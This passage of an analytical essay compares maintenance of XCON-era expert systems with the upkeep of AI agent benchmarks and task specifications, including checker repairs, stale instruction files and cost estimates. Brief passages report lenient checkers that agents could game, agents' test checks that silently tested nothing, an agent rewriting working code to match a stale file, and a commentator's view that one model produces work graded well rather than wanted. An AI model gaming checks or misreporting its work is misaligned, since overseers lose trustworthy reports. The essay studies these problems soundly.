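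4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 rules

A requirement that fitted in one line of English could take a dozen or more rules. Programmers were tempted to copy and paste rules, which could repeat a small mistake many times.

XCON's churn percentage can reflect change in the domain fairly well even if the rule language determines much of the maintenance work. If half of the requirements change and each takes one rule, half of the rules change. If each takes a dozen rules, the share is still half, but programmers have twelve times as many rules to edit. The share would differ only if the requirements that changed most often took more or fewer rules than average.

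Starting in the fall of 1988, the institute rewrote the program in Common Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, with some additions for writing rules. The new rules ran in the order they appeared in their files, and programmers arranged the files into phases. Changes became much faster, according to Gerb, and people outside the development team could sometimes read the rules.

Bobrow and colleagues had recommended writing directly in Lisp when a program needed little knowledge and the knowledge did not change often, but the Hubble group chose Lisp because its knowledge had become large and hard to change. Its solution was also nearly the opposite of AT&T's, since PROSE's compatibility rules did not specify an order, while the Hubble rules followed an explicit one. In both cases, though, maintainers no longer had to work out the order from the conditions of many separate rules. This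 makes hidden control a more likely cause of the maintenance burden than the if-then form itself.

Gerb worked on both versions and does not report how many hours changes took before or after the rewrite. As with XCON's conversion to RIME, some of the improvement might have come simply from starting again.

The rewrite did not necessarily reduce the total work. Once changes were easier, the developers added functions that would have caused major problems in OPS5, such as requests for guide stars, which the telescope used to hold its aim. Reducing the work per change can lead an organization to ask for more changes.

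The Hubble program also shows that a rule base could become difficult without XCON's size or commercial success. It had less than a sixth as many rules as XCON had in 1987, although its rules may have been much longer. Very small OPS5 programs seem to have been manageable. *Expert systems built by the Expert* describes how an astronomer with no AI experience wrote a 146-rule program and added 149 rules to another.

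### Legal systems and changes from outside

People who maintain a legal knowledge system have little control over when it needs to change. Parliament can amend an act or a court can reject an established interpretation, and either can suddenly make a correct rule wrong. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, contrast this with a system that diagnoses machine faults, which needs little attention as long as the machine stays the same.

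MAKE was a project of the University of Liverpool, the computer company ICL and the mining company British Coal. Its test case was a system to help British Coal's clerks with compensation claims for work-related injuries. The partners estimated how many changes the clerks had to absorb in a typical year.

| Source of change | Changes per year |
|---|---|
| Court judgments in British Coal cases | 10–20 |
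| Relevant judgments about other employers | 5 |
| Statutory instruments (regulations made under an act) | Up to 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 |
| British Coal policy decisions | 10–15 |
| Medical opinion, lawyers' practices, working methods and similar matters | 30 |

These add up to as many as 100 changes a year, or about two a week. They are changes in the law and in working practice, so they measure environment drift. Calculating churn from them would require knowing how many rules the system had and how many each change affected. Their advantage over DEC's estimate is that most of them are separate public or company documents that somebody could count.

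Bench-Capon and Coenen also give an example in which the wording of a rule determines how often it needs changing. One British pension was for people who were already over pensionable age on July 5, 1948. Another section of the same act set pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert in the early 1990s might have remembered this as requiring men to be at least 108 and women at least 103. That version was correct at the time, but someone would have had to edit it every July even if the law never changed.

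A rule based on birth dates, July 1883 for men and July 1888 for women, avoids the yearly edit but combines the two sections of the act in one calculation. If Parliament had changed the pensionable age, nothing in the rule would have shown that it depended on the amended section. Keeping the two sections as separate rules makes the dependence visible and lets a maintainer correct the age in one place.

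The domain sets a minimum number of changes that maintainers must make somewhere, and poor representation adds more. If the law had stayed the same for ten years, maintainers would still have had to edit the rule about ages ten times, but neither of the other two. XCON's rules that named particular models had the same weakness.

An expert system's knowledge may also keep changing when its domain is stable. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites an expert system whose developers always found one more significant change to make. Some of XCON's rule changes were probably corrections of this kind.

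The MAKE group's main remedy was to make the rules follow the structure of the written law and to link each rule to its source. In *Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1992), Bench-Capon and Coenen describe a "jeopardy tool" that would use these links to find the rules that a change put in doubt. An early version placed warning triangles on rules when somebody changed the source text. Critics objected that a useful legal system also needs experts' interpretations, which would destroy the match between rules and legislation. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that in the offices they had in mind, this expertise was also written down, as guidance for clerks, and could have its own linked rules. That is reasonable for a benefits office, but linking rules to written guidance would not have helped McDermott much in 1979, when DEC's experts recalled many exceptions only after seeing R1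 make a mistake.

### How many systems survived

Bench-Capon and Coenen thought maintenance was the greatest barrier to the routine use of legal knowledge systems. They were building maintenance tools, so they had reason to emphasize it. Maintenance appears less important in a broader survey of commercial systems.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving.

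Many systems were short-lived, and Gill found that managerial problems mattered more than failure to meet technical or economic goals. Users did not accept a system, a company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities shifted.

Maintenance directly caused only one of these problems, but it is closely connected with another, the loss of developers, because they were the people who understood the rules. DEC could spend several months training replacements with help from Carnegie Mellon, and the Hubble program had a colleague who could take over. A smaller company with one developer might have had nobody, and its system would then have gone out of date even if maintenance took few hours.

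The other two causes are harder to interpret. Users may reject a system because its answers are stale, or because they never liked it. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider believed that AT&T would have discontinued its family of applications without work on usability, including explanations of how the programs reached their conclusions. An organization may also lose interest in a system first and then stop paying for maintenance, which makes the rules stale.

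Gill's findings therefore count against the idea that companies abandoned most early systems because maintenance cost more than the systems were worth, since that would have been an economic failure. The findings fit better with the explanation that companies had not arranged for anyone to do the maintenance. As Bench-Capon and Coenen argued, expected costs could still have discouraged other organizations from building a system, and those organizations would not appear in a catalogue of applications.

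### Why XCON is unusually well documented

Suppose two companies each spend $1.2 million a year on 12 people to maintain a configuration program. One program saves its owner $25 million a year and the other saves $1 million. The second company has good reason to drop its program, perhaps before anyone has written about it. Only the first program is likely to leave a record as long as XCON's, even though both had the same maintenance burden.

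XCON survived because DEC found it valuable enough to maintain, so researchers were able to study it. Its success also added to the maintenance burden, since each computer DEC added to XCON brought future product changes. Bench-Capon and Coenen mention the "ever growing team maintaining XCON" but don't say how large it was.

This selection can mislead in two directions. Companies dropped some systems that were too expensive to maintain, so looking only at the surviving systems will make maintenance seem more affordable than it was. But researchers had more reason to write about maintenance when it caused trouble, so the systems with detailed maintenance records may have been unusually demanding.

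*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but a published description shows only that a system was working when the description was written. For example, Lindenmayer and colleagues described the Hubble program after 17 months of operation, before the institute replaced its OPS5 rules.

Gill's method was better because the catalogue fixed the list of systems five years before the period ended. To find how much maintenance a system typically needed, someone would have had to start with such a list and record the hours spent on each system for as long as its owner kept it.

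## What agent task specifications contain and how they go stale

Benchmarks for AI agents provide something close to a maintenance record, which most early expert systems lack. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools or operating websites. A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a way of scoring each one, and its maintainers often publish their repairs. Many benchmarks score tasks with formal task specifications, which are statements of what an agent must achieve or avoid that a computer can check.

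### One refund, specified three ways

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents in settings that include an online shop. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a task from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, in which a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and get the refund on a Mastercard. The shop refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, so the agent should refuse the Mastercard and refund the gift card. The shop's policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, also requires the customer's explicit consent before any such change.

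The three specifications below illustrate this task in simplified form, using three yes-or-no facts: *confirm* (the customer agrees), *refund* (the agent issues a refund) and *allowed* (the money goes to a permitted destination).

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. In temporal logic, the refund task could be

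(¬refund U confirm) ∧ G(refund → allowed) ∧ F refund

U means "until", G means "always" and F means "eventually". The agent must not issue a refund until the customer confirms, every refund must go to a permitted destination, and a refund must eventually happen.

A reward machine is a small automaton that pays out reward as events occur. The definition in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has a set of states U, a set of yes-or-no facts P, and two functions:

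δᵘ: U × 2ᴾ → U and δʳ: U × U → ℝ

An agent task specification can include a transition function, which determines the next state from the current state and the facts that are currently true, and a reward function, which sets the reward for moving between two states. One state marks success, and another marks failure that the agent can't undo.

| Current state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
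|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for consent | confirm | Ready to refund | 0 |
| Waiting for consent | refund | Failed | 0 |
| Ready to refund | refund, allowed | Succeeded | 1 |
| Ready to refund | refund, not allowed | Failed | 0 |

Anything else leaves the state unchanged. The two forms are closely related, and *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that researchers can convert many temporal-logic tasks into reward machines that give a reward of 1 for success. This machine differs slightly from the formula because it stops at the first refund, so only the formula would detect a second refund sent to the Mastercard.

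The third form is a program that inspects the database after the conversation ends. It passes the agent if

- the order's status is "return requested",
- the refund destination is the original payment method or a gift card in the profile,
- the amount is $989.70, and
- no other record has changed.

τ-bench works in roughly this way. Its developers list the correct changes for each task, and the benchmark compares the agent's final database with the one those changes would produce. Such a check can detect a wrong amount or damage to another customer's order, which the formula would miss. But it can't tell whether the agent asked for consent, because the database looks the same either way.

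All three forms depend on details of the shop's software and policy. The formula and the reward machine use the same facts, so they share the same assumptions.

| Assumption about | Formula and reward machine | Database check |
|---|---|---|
| Field names | The code that computes *allowed* must find the payment method and the gift cards | The program names the status, destination and amount fields |
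| Tools | A call to one particular tool counts as *refund* | Matters only if the maintainers produce the correct database by running tools |
| Pages | If the agent uses a website, a certain button or message must signal each event | None, if the program reads the database directly |
| Policy | Permitted destinations, and consent before a refund | Permitted destinations and the correct amount |

The formula relies on other code to supply its facts, which is the only reason it looks independent of the shop's software. That code can easily detect a tool call, but it may need another language model to decide whether a customer's message amounts to consent. If it does, part of the formal specification depends on a judgment that nobody has formalized.

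### Results, procedures and instructions

A specification of what counts as done lets the agent choose the steps. A procedure for the same refund would list them: find the customer's account, look up the order, state the amount, ask for consent and call the refund tool. The formula's consent clause restricts the sequence of events but doesn't specify how to find the customer's order. XCON's rules were mostly procedural in this sense, since they built a configuration step by step.

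The shop's written policy, a third kind of document, requires the agent to identify customers by email, or by name and zip code, and to make only one tool call at a time. It mixes procedure with limits on the result. Because it is in plain language, the agent has to interpret it and no program can check it directly.

These documents go out of date at different rates. If the shop moves its refund form to another menu, a recorded sequence of clicks stops working, but the correct final database stays the same. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, relies on this difference. It checks only the information an agent finally returns, not the pages it visited, which is expected to make its tasks less sensitive to website changes.

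### What breaks when the environment changes

A specification can go stale because of a change in its vocabulary, its checker, the policy behind it or the goal itself.

| What changes | Example | Effect of the stale specification |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Developers rename the refund tool | *refund* never becomes true |
| Checker | The shop redesigns the page where the checker looks for a receipt | Correct refunds fail |
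| Policy | Refunds above $500 now need a manager's approval | An immediate refund of $989.70 still passes |
| Goal | The shop now wants to replace returned goods instead of refunding them | A refund still counts as success |

Some of these failures alert somebody through an error message or a sudden run of failures, while others are silent. The renamed tool can cause both kinds at once. If *refund* is never true, F refund fails on every run, which a maintainer would soon notice. But G(refund → allowed) is then true on every run, because the monitor detects no refunds to test. A monitor that contained only this prohibition would approve a refund to any card without any sign of trouble.

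A redesigned page is easier to notice, but its effect is easy to mistake for a decline in the agent's performance, because scores fall when the checker marks completed tasks as failed.

Policy changes are the most dangerous kind of change for a database check. Under the new $500 limit, the old checker would pass an agent that refunded the tablet at once and fail one that waited for a manager. Developers who used that score to train the agent would be teaching it to break the shop's policy. Testing the checker with a known correct solution would not reveal the problem, because that solution would also follow the old policy.

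The maintainers also have to know which policy is in force. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an agent has to write a shop's support policy from emails, transcripts and other company records, some of which conflict. A simulated manager knows which version is current, but a real shop may have to search for someone who does.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with their code. The agent reads it to learn how to run the tests, where things are and which conventions to follow. The instructions are in plain language rather than a formal specification, but they refer to an environment that keeps changing. Public version histories record every edit to these files.

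In *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues studied 2,303 such files from 1,925 open-source projects. Depending on the tool, 59 to 67 percent of the files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of edits). The median gap between commits was about one day for two of the tools and three days for the third. The files had 10,659 commits in total, or about 4.6 each, including the one that created the file.

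Of 100 edits that the researchers read closely, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 removed some, with some edits doing more than one of these. Because additions outnumber removals, old instructions tend to stay. Companies may revise their files less often. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Those files could be neglected or still correct.

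Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked the instruction files of 356 repositories for stale names of functions, files and other pieces of code. Of 18,048 names that existed in the code when the file was first committed, 230 (1.27 percent) had since disappeared, affecting 82 repositories (23 percent). When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the apparent cases, only 32 were clearly genuine, which would reduce the share of stale names to about 0.8 percent. The method also missed anything programmers added to the files later.

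The average repository had about 51 of these names. If each had an independent 1.27 percent chance of being stale, about 48 percent of repositories would have had at least one stale name, roughly twice the share Treude and Baltes found. So stale names must have been concentrated in certain repositories, either because those projects changed more or because their files named more things.

It is less clear that the files help. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from projects with developer-written files and 300 from projects without them. The developer-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percent, which could easily have been chance. Files generated by a language model lowered it slightly, which could also have been chance, and increased costs by 20 to 23 percent. Another study, cited in *Does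 the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced. Neither result separates current instructions from stale ones.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (late 2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues took three stale instructions from real projects and tested how two models fixed bugs with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed. The experiment covered 22 tasks and 732 runs. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that the project had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests there, but the agents had usually sent its output through a second command to shorten it, so the computer reported the second command's success instead of the test command's result. In 19 of one model's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

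The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a benchmark that recorded only success would have missed the problem. The measurable effect was that one of the models made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, an increase of a third. Of the other two instructions, agents followed one in about two-thirds of runs and never used the other, because their tasks didn't require it. None of the agents corrected the file, so the mistake would have remained for later runs.

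Stale instructions did more damage in Xu and Wu's experiment, where they concerned how to write code. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code, for example by asking for a different way of reporting messages. The agents followed the stale file in 90.1 percent of 720 choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. When Xu and Wu added one sentence giving priority to existing code, the agents followed the code in 91.4 percent of choices. Every project was designed to contain a conflict, so these figures don't measure how often agents encounter stale instructions.

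### Web tasks that expired

Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, stored the sequence of actions a person took to complete each one. About two years later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 of these tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47 percent were no longer possible or had outdated recorded actions. Since the recordings were procedures, the share of tasks with an outdated goal was probably much lower.

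Xue and colleagues replaced the collection with Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Each task is a plain-language request, and a language model judges screenshots of the agent's work, so neither the request nor the evaluation is a formal specification. The public update log is still useful because it identifies and dates each replacement. The maintainers replaced six tasks in April 2025, 36 that November and another ten by January 2, 2026. Some websites had changed, and others had started using CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors.

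Three of the six tasks that the maintainers replaced in April needed replacing again in November. At November's overall rate of 12 percent, the expected number was less than one. Six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the repeats suggest that some websites account for a disproportionate share of the upkeep.

WebVoyager, another widely used task set, contains 643 web tasks. Its creators have not actively maintained it, according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), so each group that uses it decides which tasks to drop or change. The makers of one agent, Browser Use, excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another company changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is easier to find. *RMSWeb* (2026) also leaves out 55 tasks, but it bases its selection on Browser Use's, so the count is not independent. *Back to Basics*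 (2026) leaves out 107, only 16 of them because of outdated text.

These exclusions are a poor guide to the work a business does to keep its specifications current, because researchers can drop an expired task, but a shop still has to issue refunds after it redesigns its website.

Fixed reference answers have a similar weakness. In a test on live websites, *WebFovea* (2026) found that the official answers to 13 of 100 tasks no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity, so an agent that correctly reported the current figure would have failed.

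### Repairs to formal checkers

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in which an agent uses the command line and a program then checks the result. These checkers are formal specifications, and the benchmark's developers reviewed them carefully before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports problems in 28 of the tasks, found through user reports, records of earlier runs, AI reviewers and human maintainers.

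| Problem | Share of the 28 tasks |
|---|---|
| The test and the instructions disagreed | 57% |
| Something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or website | 43% |
| The task had too little time, memory or disk space, or another fault in its setup | 29% |

Some tasks had more than one problem. Environment drift affected 12 of them, or 13 percent of the benchmark. The most common fault was probably there from the start. In one task, for instance, the test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this.

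The repairs changed some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points and their rank by up to three places. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15 percent to above 50 percent, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

Buchanan and colleagues looked for drift by rerunning each task's reference solution, which was already known to be correct. This was more dependable than asking cheaper AI reviewers, which often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. A rerun can't detect a change that leaves both the old solution and the old test working, such as a new refund limit, so the 13 percent includes only drift that broke the reference solution.

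The best evidence on labor comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks such as editing spreadsheets and using a browser. Its developers spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in April 2024. Fifteen months later, as XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) recounts, about ten people spent roughly two months dealing with some 300 reported issues. At 150 hours per person per month, that is

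10 × 2 × 150 ÷ 300 = 10 hours per issue

The same account says the team reviewed and fixed the issues "over the past month", which would halve the figure. By either figure, the repairs took several times as long as the checks before release. The repairs covered ambiguous instructions and overly strict tests as well as changed websites, and XLANG Lab does not say how many issues were of each kind.

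Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed all 361 tasks in common use, reports that further repairs after July 2025 changed about 10 percent of the instructions. About 10 percent of the tasks depended on live websites. One of these tasks was to find a cheap hotel in New York. Its checker looked for page elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's code, so even a small redesign could have made the task impossible to pass.

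Epoch AI also found checkers that were too lenient. One task was to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260 percent. The checker tested only whether the zoom level had decreased, so an agent could have passed by zooming out to an unreadable 10 percent.

Some checkers in τ²-bench, the benchmark that contains the refund task, are also too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) tested the benchmark's official checkers by giving them deliberately wrong results. In 33 of 146 tasks, the checker accepted a result that was close but wrong. In another 24, the database comparison passed an agent that had done nothing. These faults may have been there from the beginning, but they show that a checker can reward the wrong outcome without producing an error.

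The reverse error is common too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures in five benchmarks and judged that 15.3 percent were wrongly scored (margin of error range about 10 to 22 percent). In most of these the checker had rejected correct work, and in the rest the task was broken. In WebArena, the checker had rejected correct work in 5 of 23 failures. Drift is an unlikely cause, because WebArena runs on its own copies of websites, which only its maintainers change. Even so, *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks and had to repair checkers and clarify instructions.

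Ambiguous policies cause further repairs. τ³-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark, changed 29 of its 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that the maintainers allowed a workaround in one task and refused it in another, though the same policy clause governs both. They added instructions to each task and left the clause unchanged. Anyone who writes another task under that clause will have to work out which decision applies.

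### The missing yearly rate

None of these studies gives a yearly churn rate comparable with DEC's estimate that half of XCON's rules changed each year. Most count items that were wrong on one date, but measuring churn requires counting items that maintainers edited or removed over a year.

| Collection | Formal specification? | Share affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | No | 15% replaced | April 2025 to January 2026, excluding the April batch |
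| Mind2Web | No, recorded procedures | 47% invalid or outdated | About two years |
| Instruction files | No | 1.27% of checked names stale | From each file's first commit to the 2026 study |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | 31% repaired, 13% because of drift | From release to one audit |
| OSWorld | Yes, but the figure is for plain-language instructions | About 10% changed | From July 2025 to Epoch AI's review |
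| τ³-bench airline tasks | Yes | 58% changed | One revision |

Online-Mind2Web comes closest to providing a rate, because its log covers a known period and a fixed number of tasks. It records 46 of 300 tasks replaced in nine months, or about 20 percent a year. But this rate is for plain-language tasks on public websites, and it includes tasks lost to CAPTCHAs, which would not affect an agent working in a company's own systems.

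*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) describes a planned large study of when and how often instruction files change. Much of the data needed for a similar study of formal checkers is already public. Terminal-Bench and OSWorld keep their checkers in open repositories, so a researcher could compare copies from a year apart, count the checkers that had changed in meaning, and use the maintainers' notes to tell which changes responded to drift and which corrected old mistakes.

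## Whether XCON's record predicts the cost of agent specifications

With no yearly churn rate for formal agent specifications, a forecast of their upkeep has to argue from XCON and the few cases like it. The argument has four premises:

1. The environment that a specification refers to changes often.
2. The specification names details that change.
3. Each repair takes skilled human time.
4. That time does not fall as the specification grows.

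If all four are true, upkeep becomes a permanent and large cost.

It is easier to show that the cost will be permanent than that it will be large. If the environment keeps changing, the specification depends on it and people have to make the repairs, they will have repairs to make every year. The size of the cost depends on the yearly hours of work, which, as in the formula for DEC's staffing, are the number of clauses times the churn times the hours people spend on each changed clause. The pace of change and the number of details in the specification determine the churn, and the difficulty of the repairs determines the hours per change. All four premises could be true of a specification that still took few hours to maintain.

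### How often the environment changes

DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and some of AT&T's products came close to that rate. The best available figure for agents' web tasks is about 20 percent a year.

Agents also depend on a model that can change, a source of change that XCON hardly had. XCON's rules changed language twice in its first decade. Developers were already testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers to revisit their task prompts and AGENTS.md files to avoid overloading the model with text. Model changes affect plain-language instructions much more than formal specifications, since a temporal-logic formula means the same thing whichever model is running.

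DEC and AT&T may be poor guides to other organizations, because both sold equipment with an unusual number of options. Wright and colleagues noticed a trend toward fewer options even at AT&T. A company also controls much of the software its agents use, so it could require anyone who renames a tool to update the specification at the same time.

However, XCON's maintainers still had a lot of work even though DEC designed the computers that XCON configured. AT&T's engineers had the same experience with their own company's products. They thought part of the solution was for designers to tell them about changes early, but early notice only gives maintainers more time to prepare and doesn't reduce the number of changes. It is therefore fair to assume frequent change for public websites and for businesses like DEC's, but someone would have to measure how often a company's internal software changes.

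### Whether describing only the result avoids the details

XCON's rules encoded how to configure a computer. A task specification can describe just the finished result and leave a capable model to work out the steps, so it might omit most of the kinds of detail that became outdated in XCON.

Most of the conditions in DEC's rule for the RL02 disk drive dealt at least partly with the order of work. A specification of the result could replace those conditions with one requirement, that every drive has a space that fits it and a suitable cable to a suitable controller. If a database supplied the sizes and cable types, the same requirement would cover drives that DEC had not yet designed. Models can also fill some gaps in people's requests. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as using context to fill routine gaps, asking a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waiting for a reply before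 making consequential decisions.

The 1980 rule counts give a rough idea of how much shorter such a specification could be. Only 37 percent of R1's rules placed parts, connected them, or dealt with missing parts, and a description of the result would need few of the other rules.

A shorter specification may still need as many repairs, because the discarded rules may be the stable ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 rules change each year, all of them among the 400 that mention products. Removing the other 600 leaves maintainers with the same 150 rules to change, and the churn rises from 15 percent to 37.5 percent. The result-only form saves work only where it also removes the details that change, as the general requirement for disk drives does.

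Some details have to stay, because a program that checks a refund must look up the destination and the amount in particular fields of the shop's database. It also needs the shop's policy, which a model can't work out from general knowledge. Nothing about tablets or credit cards implies that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. Similarly, an engineer who understood AT&T's equipment perfectly could not have deduced all of its compatibility rules. Most followed from the physical structure of the equipment, but Wright and colleagues explain that some were artificial limits set by marketing, some made products easier to order and others kept manufacturing costs down.

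The specification could refer to the policy document instead of repeating the limit. That leaves one less copy to become outdated, but somebody still has to keep the document current. If the document is in plain language, the checker also needs a model to interpret it, so that part of the check is no longer formal. The agent could instead ask a person, but the answer settles only one refund. The agent has to ask again for the next one unless somebody records the answer, which adds a clause to maintain.

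Leaving requirements unstated also causes problems when models do not supply them. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test of coding agents for the security company Endor Labs, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1 percent on whether its code worked and 34.1 percent on whether it was secure. If both figures cover the same tasks, the agent wrote working code that failed the security measure on at least 48 percent of them. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing such a gap. Still, a developer who wants secure code from such an agent has good reason to test for security and to include it in the specification, which makes the specification longer.

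Specifications that describe results can therefore leave out much of XCON's detail about procedure and some of its detail about products, but they still have to include arbitrary policies and the names that a checker needs.

### Whether models can take over the repairs

The estimates of about eight hours per rule for XCON and five to ten hours per issue for OSWorld are both for human work. A language model can now draft and test many such repairs.

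Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a demanding test of that ability. Models make changes to large open-source projects and are graded on the kind of criteria that maintainers use to decide whether to accept a contribution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent. These scores are not success rates, because each solution earns partial credit for the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails an essential one. The tasks are also much larger than a typical repair to a specification. Their reference solutions change an average of 89 percent more lines of code than those in the previous version, on which the same two models scored 54.6 and 53.3 percent. A model that can make some of these changes to a maintainer's standard should seldom have trouble updating a specification when a tool is renamed.

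Drafting is also cheap. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. Suppose one repair takes 200,000 tokens of reading and 20,000 of writing:

0.2 × $8 + 0.02 × $40 = $2.40

The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, would cost 60 cents. At $100 an hour, four hours of an engineer's time costs $400 and six minutes costs $10. Even a six-minute review would cost about four times as much as the larger model's draft.

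Human time then depends on who confirms that the repaired specification still expresses the intended goal, and how long that takes. Suppose the online shop from the refund example introduces store credit. Agents start issuing refunds as store credit, and the checker fails them because its list of permitted destinations contains only the original payment method and gift cards. A model could add store credit to the list or instruct the agents not to use it. Both repairs would run without errors, but the right one depends on whether the shop wants to give refunds as store credit, which nobody can determine by testing the code.

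Other repairs should not change what counts as success, and a computer can confirm this for most of them. If developers rename the refund tool, a program can replace the old name in recorded runs and check that the new checker gives the same verdicts as the old one. After a policy change, some verdicts should differ. If refunds above $500 now need approval, and 40 of 1,000 recorded refunds exceeded that amount, a correct repair can change the verdict only on those 40. Someone who knows the policy could review a few of them, perhaps in minutes, without reading the code.

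AT&T's experience suggests that such reviews are worthwhile. When its developers inspected PROSE's code, a product expert usually took part and often corrected their misunderstandings of the product. Product experts could follow the language with a little help. The developers were competent programmers, but their mistakes were about AT&T's ordering rules, so better programming would not have prevented them.

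Models make mistakes of this kind too. Cognition finds that they struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often has great trouble working out what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, based partly on users' comments, but it is a reason not to rely on a second model as the only reviewer.

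Maintaining agent specifications still takes skilled human time. DEC needed people who could write OPS5, whereas a company with a good coding model mainly needs someone who knows what the company wants, and needs that person much more for policy changes than for renamed tools.

### What happens as the specification grows

Total maintenance work can rise even if each repair takes less time. If a specification doubles in size and the time per repair falls by a fifth, total work increases by 60 percent (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). The time per repair would have to halve to keep the total constant. The claim that repair time does not fall is therefore stronger than necessary.

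XCON's record supports the claim for changes to existing rules, which had more possible side effects as the rule base grew, but not for new functions, which programmers added to R1 easily in 1980.

DEC also limited the problem by dividing XCON's rules into modules and letting maintainers specialize. Wright and colleagues report that it did this because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. A specialist might not have had more to read as the other modules grew, but DEC needed a maintainer for every module, including those that rarely changed.

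Whether agent specifications have the same problem depends on how much their clauses affect each other. Terminal-Bench has a separate checker for each task, so adding a task does not make the existing checkers harder to repair. But the clauses of a single policy do affect each other. Suppose one clause requires the agent to finish every refund before the conversation ends, and a new one requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. The agent can follow both when refunding a $30 cable, but not when refunding a $989.70 tablet if the manager doesn't answer before the conversation ends.

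This is still an easier problem than XCON's. Its maintainers had to predict which rule would fire next. In a temporal-logic formula, the order of clauses joined by "and" makes no difference, and each clause can only rule out more behaviour. For many such formulas, a computer can also determine whether any sequence of events satisfies all the clauses, though this check does not detect clauses that are consistent with each other but out of date.

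Models also reduce the cost of reading. If a specification has 6,000 clauses of 50 tokens each, GPT-6.2 Astra can read all 300,000 tokens for $2.40. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for text it has recently stored for reuse, so rereading the clauses soon afterwards would cost 12 cents. It would therefore be affordable to check each repair against all the other clauses, which no XCON maintainer could have done.

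A model that reads everything may still misjudge what to change. Cognition says models have trouble anticipating the long-term consequences of a change. A model can add an exception in seconds, and if it adds hundreds, the rule base could become as "convoluted" as McDermott found R1 before the 1980 rewrite. The model might be able to handle that, but the person who has to confirm what the rules mean would find it harder. A model could also do the tidying that took McDermott's group four person-months, with the old and new versions compared on recorded runs. Growth is therefore a weaker reason to expect high costs than it was for XCON, except where a person must understand how a large number of clauses work together.

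### A calculation for 6,000 clauses

The following inputs are invented, apart from a size close to XCON's in 1987. Each person works 1,800 hours a year.

| Churn | Human time per change | Clauses changed | Hours per year | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 3,000 | 12,000 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 4 hours | 600 | 2,400 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6 minutes | 3,000 | 300 | 0.2 |
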